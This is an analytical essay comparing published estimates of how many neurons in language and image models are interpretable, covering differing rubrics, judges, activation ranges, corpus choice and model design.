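Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons. One of the researchers interpreted and scored a sample of neurons and sparse autoencoder latents without knowing which were which. The rubric gave up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well it fit the activating tokens, 3 for how well it fit the words the neuron or latent promoted, and 3 for how specific it was, for a maximum of 14. Bricken and colleagues considered anything that scored above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0 because the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

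Top examples can make a polysemantic neuron look as if it has a single meaning, so the researchers divided each unit's range, from zero to its highest activation, into 11 equal intervals and scored examples from different intervals separately. Equal intervals still give strong activations more weight than a random sample of active tokens would, since most activations are usually weak. The scoring was also slow, and the annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 units, or about 2.5 of the 11 intervals per unit.

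An automated test in the same study gave slightly more favorable results for neurons. Claude read a description of each unit and judged which words the unit makes more likely. It was right 58% of the time for neurons and 74% for latents, compared with 50% for guessing.

OpenAI's project tested all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL by simulation, in which GPT-4 predicts a neuron's activations from a description of it. Cammarata, who started the project, writes that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable "by our most generous measure". That is about 5,200 neurons, several times the number that scored at least 0.8, so the cutoff was presumably lower. The generous measure was probably the score on a mixture of top and random excerpts. According to Bau Lab, OpenAI reported that score partly to see how well its method would work if polysemantic neurons weren't a problem.

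*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reanalysed the data, reports a much lower average score of 0.15. Some of the failures were due to GPT-4's limitations. OpenAI found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 couldn't explain, and descriptions written by people scored better, though still poorly. The 1.7% is therefore probably too low an estimate of the share of neurons a person could understand.

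Cammarata's figure of 90% for poles with one main job comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. The main job often has small, related offshoots. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In smaller samples, considering only strong activations, Cammarata found that closer to 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. This standard is looser because it also includes poles with two related jobs. Cammarata treats all these numbers as rough.

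| | Bricken and colleagues | OpenAI | Cammarata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Median neuron scored 0 out of 14 | About 1.7% of neurons | About 90% of poles |
| Model | One layer, 512 neurons | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Activation range | 11 equal intervals from zero to the maximum | Probably top and random excerpts | No standard cut-off for all neurons |
| Judge | One researcher | GPT-4 | Cammarata's team |
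| Pass mark | Above 8 for "quite interpretable" | A correlation, probably below 0.8 | One job is the main one |
| Rule for one pattern | One interpretation, scored for fit and specificity | One short description predicts the activations | Related offshoots belong to the main job |

None of these figures is a precision at k. The first is a sum of ratings, the second is based on a correlation, and Cammarata's is the share of poles with one main job. That share doesn't measure how many of a pole's top examples fit its main job. If the main job covered 30 of the top 50 examples for every pole, 100% of poles could have one main job while precision at 50 was 0.60.

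Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately can make a network look more interpretable. The west/east coast neuron has two patterns in total but only one per pole. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons. Separate counting can't explain the median of 0 in 2023, because the neurons in that model use ReLU and have no negative activations.

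### Different verdicts on the Titanic neuron

Cammarata's Titanic neuron also activates weakly on other voyages and on technology of the era, such as steam engines. It sometimes activates just before the word "boat".

Suppose 1,000 excerpts activate this neuron. Of these, 500 are about the Titanic, 200 about other voyages, 150 about technology of the era, and 100 come just before "boat". The other 50 have no clear pattern. If the top 50 are all about the Titanic, the share that fits depends on the description and the range of activations:

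| Description | Top 50 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The Titanic | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The Titanic or other voyages | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| The Titanic, other voyages or technology of the era | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Any of these, or "boat" comes next | 1.00 | 0.95 |

In this invented example, with a pass mark of 0.80, every description passes on the top 50 examples, but only the last two pass on all 1,000. A researcher who counts topics could say that the neuron responds to four topics, or to one topic with three related subtopics. Cammarata says that the share of neurons that respond to one thing depends on how far down the activations one looks and on what counts as one thing. For example, idioms with similar meanings in two languages could be one pattern or two.

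A broader description is useful if it predicts new cases. "Technology of the era" does this if the Titanic neuron also responds to early airships and telegraphs, but if the neuron responds only to the steam engines that suggested the phrase, the description is closer to a list of things already seen.

Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons growing offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the first and last patterns unrelated. The training history is good evidence that they are connected, but it would be easy to invent a similar chain between almost any two topics. Mixing real offshoots with patterns from other neurons would test whether judges connect the real ones more often.

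Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations by what they do in the network instead of by topic. They trace which earlier neurons cause each activation and which later ones it affects, then sort activations with similar connections into "modes". They report that most neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the rest. Activations on voyages and steam engines could belong to the same mode if the network handles them in the same way. A rare mode, such as the Colorado neuron's response to tornadoes, need not change how the neuron is classified if it has little effect. They still describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

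### Changes in models and tools

Some of the rise since 2023 probably comes from better models. Cammarata retrained the image model InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Researchers had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the model's last layer, but Cammarata finds 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret in the improved version. Better tools explain part of the difference, but the design matters too, because retraining the original design still produced messy late layers. In the SoLU study, a design change also let raters interpret more of the neurons.

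The original GoogLeNet had the highest average Machine Interpretability Score of the 835 models that Zimmermann and colleagues tested, even though almost nothing in its last layer is interpretable by another measure. Both results can be right, because the score averages over many layers and a polysemantic neuron can do well on the matching task used to compute it.

The effect of model size is less clear. OpenAI's method worked worse on larger models, possibly because later layers were harder to explain. Cammarata found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata also trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as cars in general, and did not combine unrelated things.

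Bricken and colleagues give a reason to expect unrelated combinations in language models. Suppose a model has one neuron, which can only be on or off, and text of four equally common kinds, each followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on for one kind, the model predicts that word perfectly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. If it turns on for two kinds, the model always has two words to choose from. The average prediction errors are:

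One kind: ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

Two kinds: ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even if the two kinds of text have nothing in common. Many kinds of real text are related and have similar next words, so combining those first may help. That would fit what Cammarata saw in small image models, but the example is too simple to show how often it happens.

Different tools can also give different results for the same model. Arora and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. Many earlier comparisons had measured the MLP's final output, which mixes the neurons' activations together. Using the activations themselves made the necessary set of units about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect then closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoder latents. This shows that some of the case against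 neurons came from measuring the MLP's output instead of the activations, though it doesn't give a share of interpretable neurons.

inneratom-ai raises a possible problem for mixture-of-experts models, in which a component called a router decides which neurons process each token. In two such models, the neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent cleanness came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Qwen3-32B has no router, so the objection doesn't apply to Cammarata's 90%. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test that figure.

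Applying the 2023 rubric to Qwen3-32B and the 2026 audit to the old one-layer model would separate these causes directly. If the audit found one main function for most of the old neurons too, the change would come mostly from the measure and the tools. If the old neurons were still uninterpretable, the change would come mostly from the models.

### Which texts the researchers used

In a November 2026 reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters objected that results like these depend on the texts used to get them, and asked what Goodfire's collection contains. The writer accepted that Goodfire's descriptions predict activations, but argued that a theory should be judged by how well it works in new situations. They suggested testing the descriptions on random words, strings known to make models behave strangely, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and made-up sequences whose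 rules the model has to learn from the prompt.

The choice of texts can change how many patterns a neuron seems to have, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT. Suppose 1% of the web excerpts that activate the Colorado neuron are about tornadoes. A researcher who reads 50 of these excerpts at random has a 61% chance of seeing none about tornadoes. Reading 300 would lower that chance to about 5%. In a collection of storm reports, the tornado pattern could be the main one. Reading more web text would not reveal a pattern that occurs only in another kind of text.

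Goodfire's methods address part of the objection. Its corpus has 10 billion tokens, so it is less likely to miss rare patterns than a small corpus. Its input-synthesis results show that the descriptions work on at least some text outside the corpus. But an unexpected response to gibberish or a system prompt would probably not show up in those new texts, or in the random text used to measure its 95% detection accuracy. Tracing how the network uses each activation helps decide whether two known patterns belong together, but it can't reveal a pattern that never occurs in the texts.

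Testing the existing descriptions on the kinds of text that testingthewaters lists would be more informative than enlarging the corpus. If accuracy stayed near 95%, the objection would be much weaker.

### Judging neurons by their output

Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron always adds the same set of numbers, scaled by its activation, so it pushes in one direction when its activation is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative, whatever the text is about. They read these directions with the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words a change inside the model makes more likely. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

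The Llama neuron that promotes "John" shows why this figure can be so low. A researcher who counts its topics would find two patterns, password cracking and the Gospels, while Shone and Dunlap would find one.

Precision at k doesn't measure how many concepts a neuron adds, because it uses only the top inputs, the description and the judge's answers. Suppose two neurons have the same top 50 excerpts, of which 45 mention Colorado. One neuron makes "Denver" and "Rockies" more likely, and the other makes "Denver" and "trombone" more likely. Both have a precision at 50 of 0.90 for "mentions Colorado", although the second adds two unrelated concepts. A neuron that adds only one concept can also score low. If half of the top examples for the "John" neuron were about passwords and half about the Gospels, neither topic would score above 0.50.

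A description can mention the next word, as in Geva and colleagues' test of prefixes, so "comes just before 'John'" might get a perfect score. But the judge would be checking which word follows in the corpus, and a neuron can activate before "John" without making the model more likely to predict it. To find out whether the neuron has that effect, researchers have to read its output weights or change its activation and observe the model's predictions.

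The 1% is a share of sampled cases, so it doesn't translate directly into a share of neurons. If researchers sampled ten cases from each of 100 neurons, 1% could mean that one neuron added two unrelated concepts every time or that ten neurons did so once each. As in the other studies, someone also has to decide which concepts are unrelated. The J-lens can also be noisy, because it averages estimates from many positions in the text and Anthropic reports that some of these positions corrupt the average. An improved version mostly discards the groups of activations that give poor results.

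Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found some evidence that reading neurons this way is useful. They chose neurons by their top examples, descriptions and J-lens results, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because the researchers picked neurons that looked suitable, the result can't be used to estimate how many others are interpretable.

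A model can be hard to follow even when most of its neurons are understood. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. inneratom-ai estimates that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged, compared with 14,000 for the smallest. If nobody could interpret 3% of those 286,000 neurons, about 8,600 would remain unexplained on every token.
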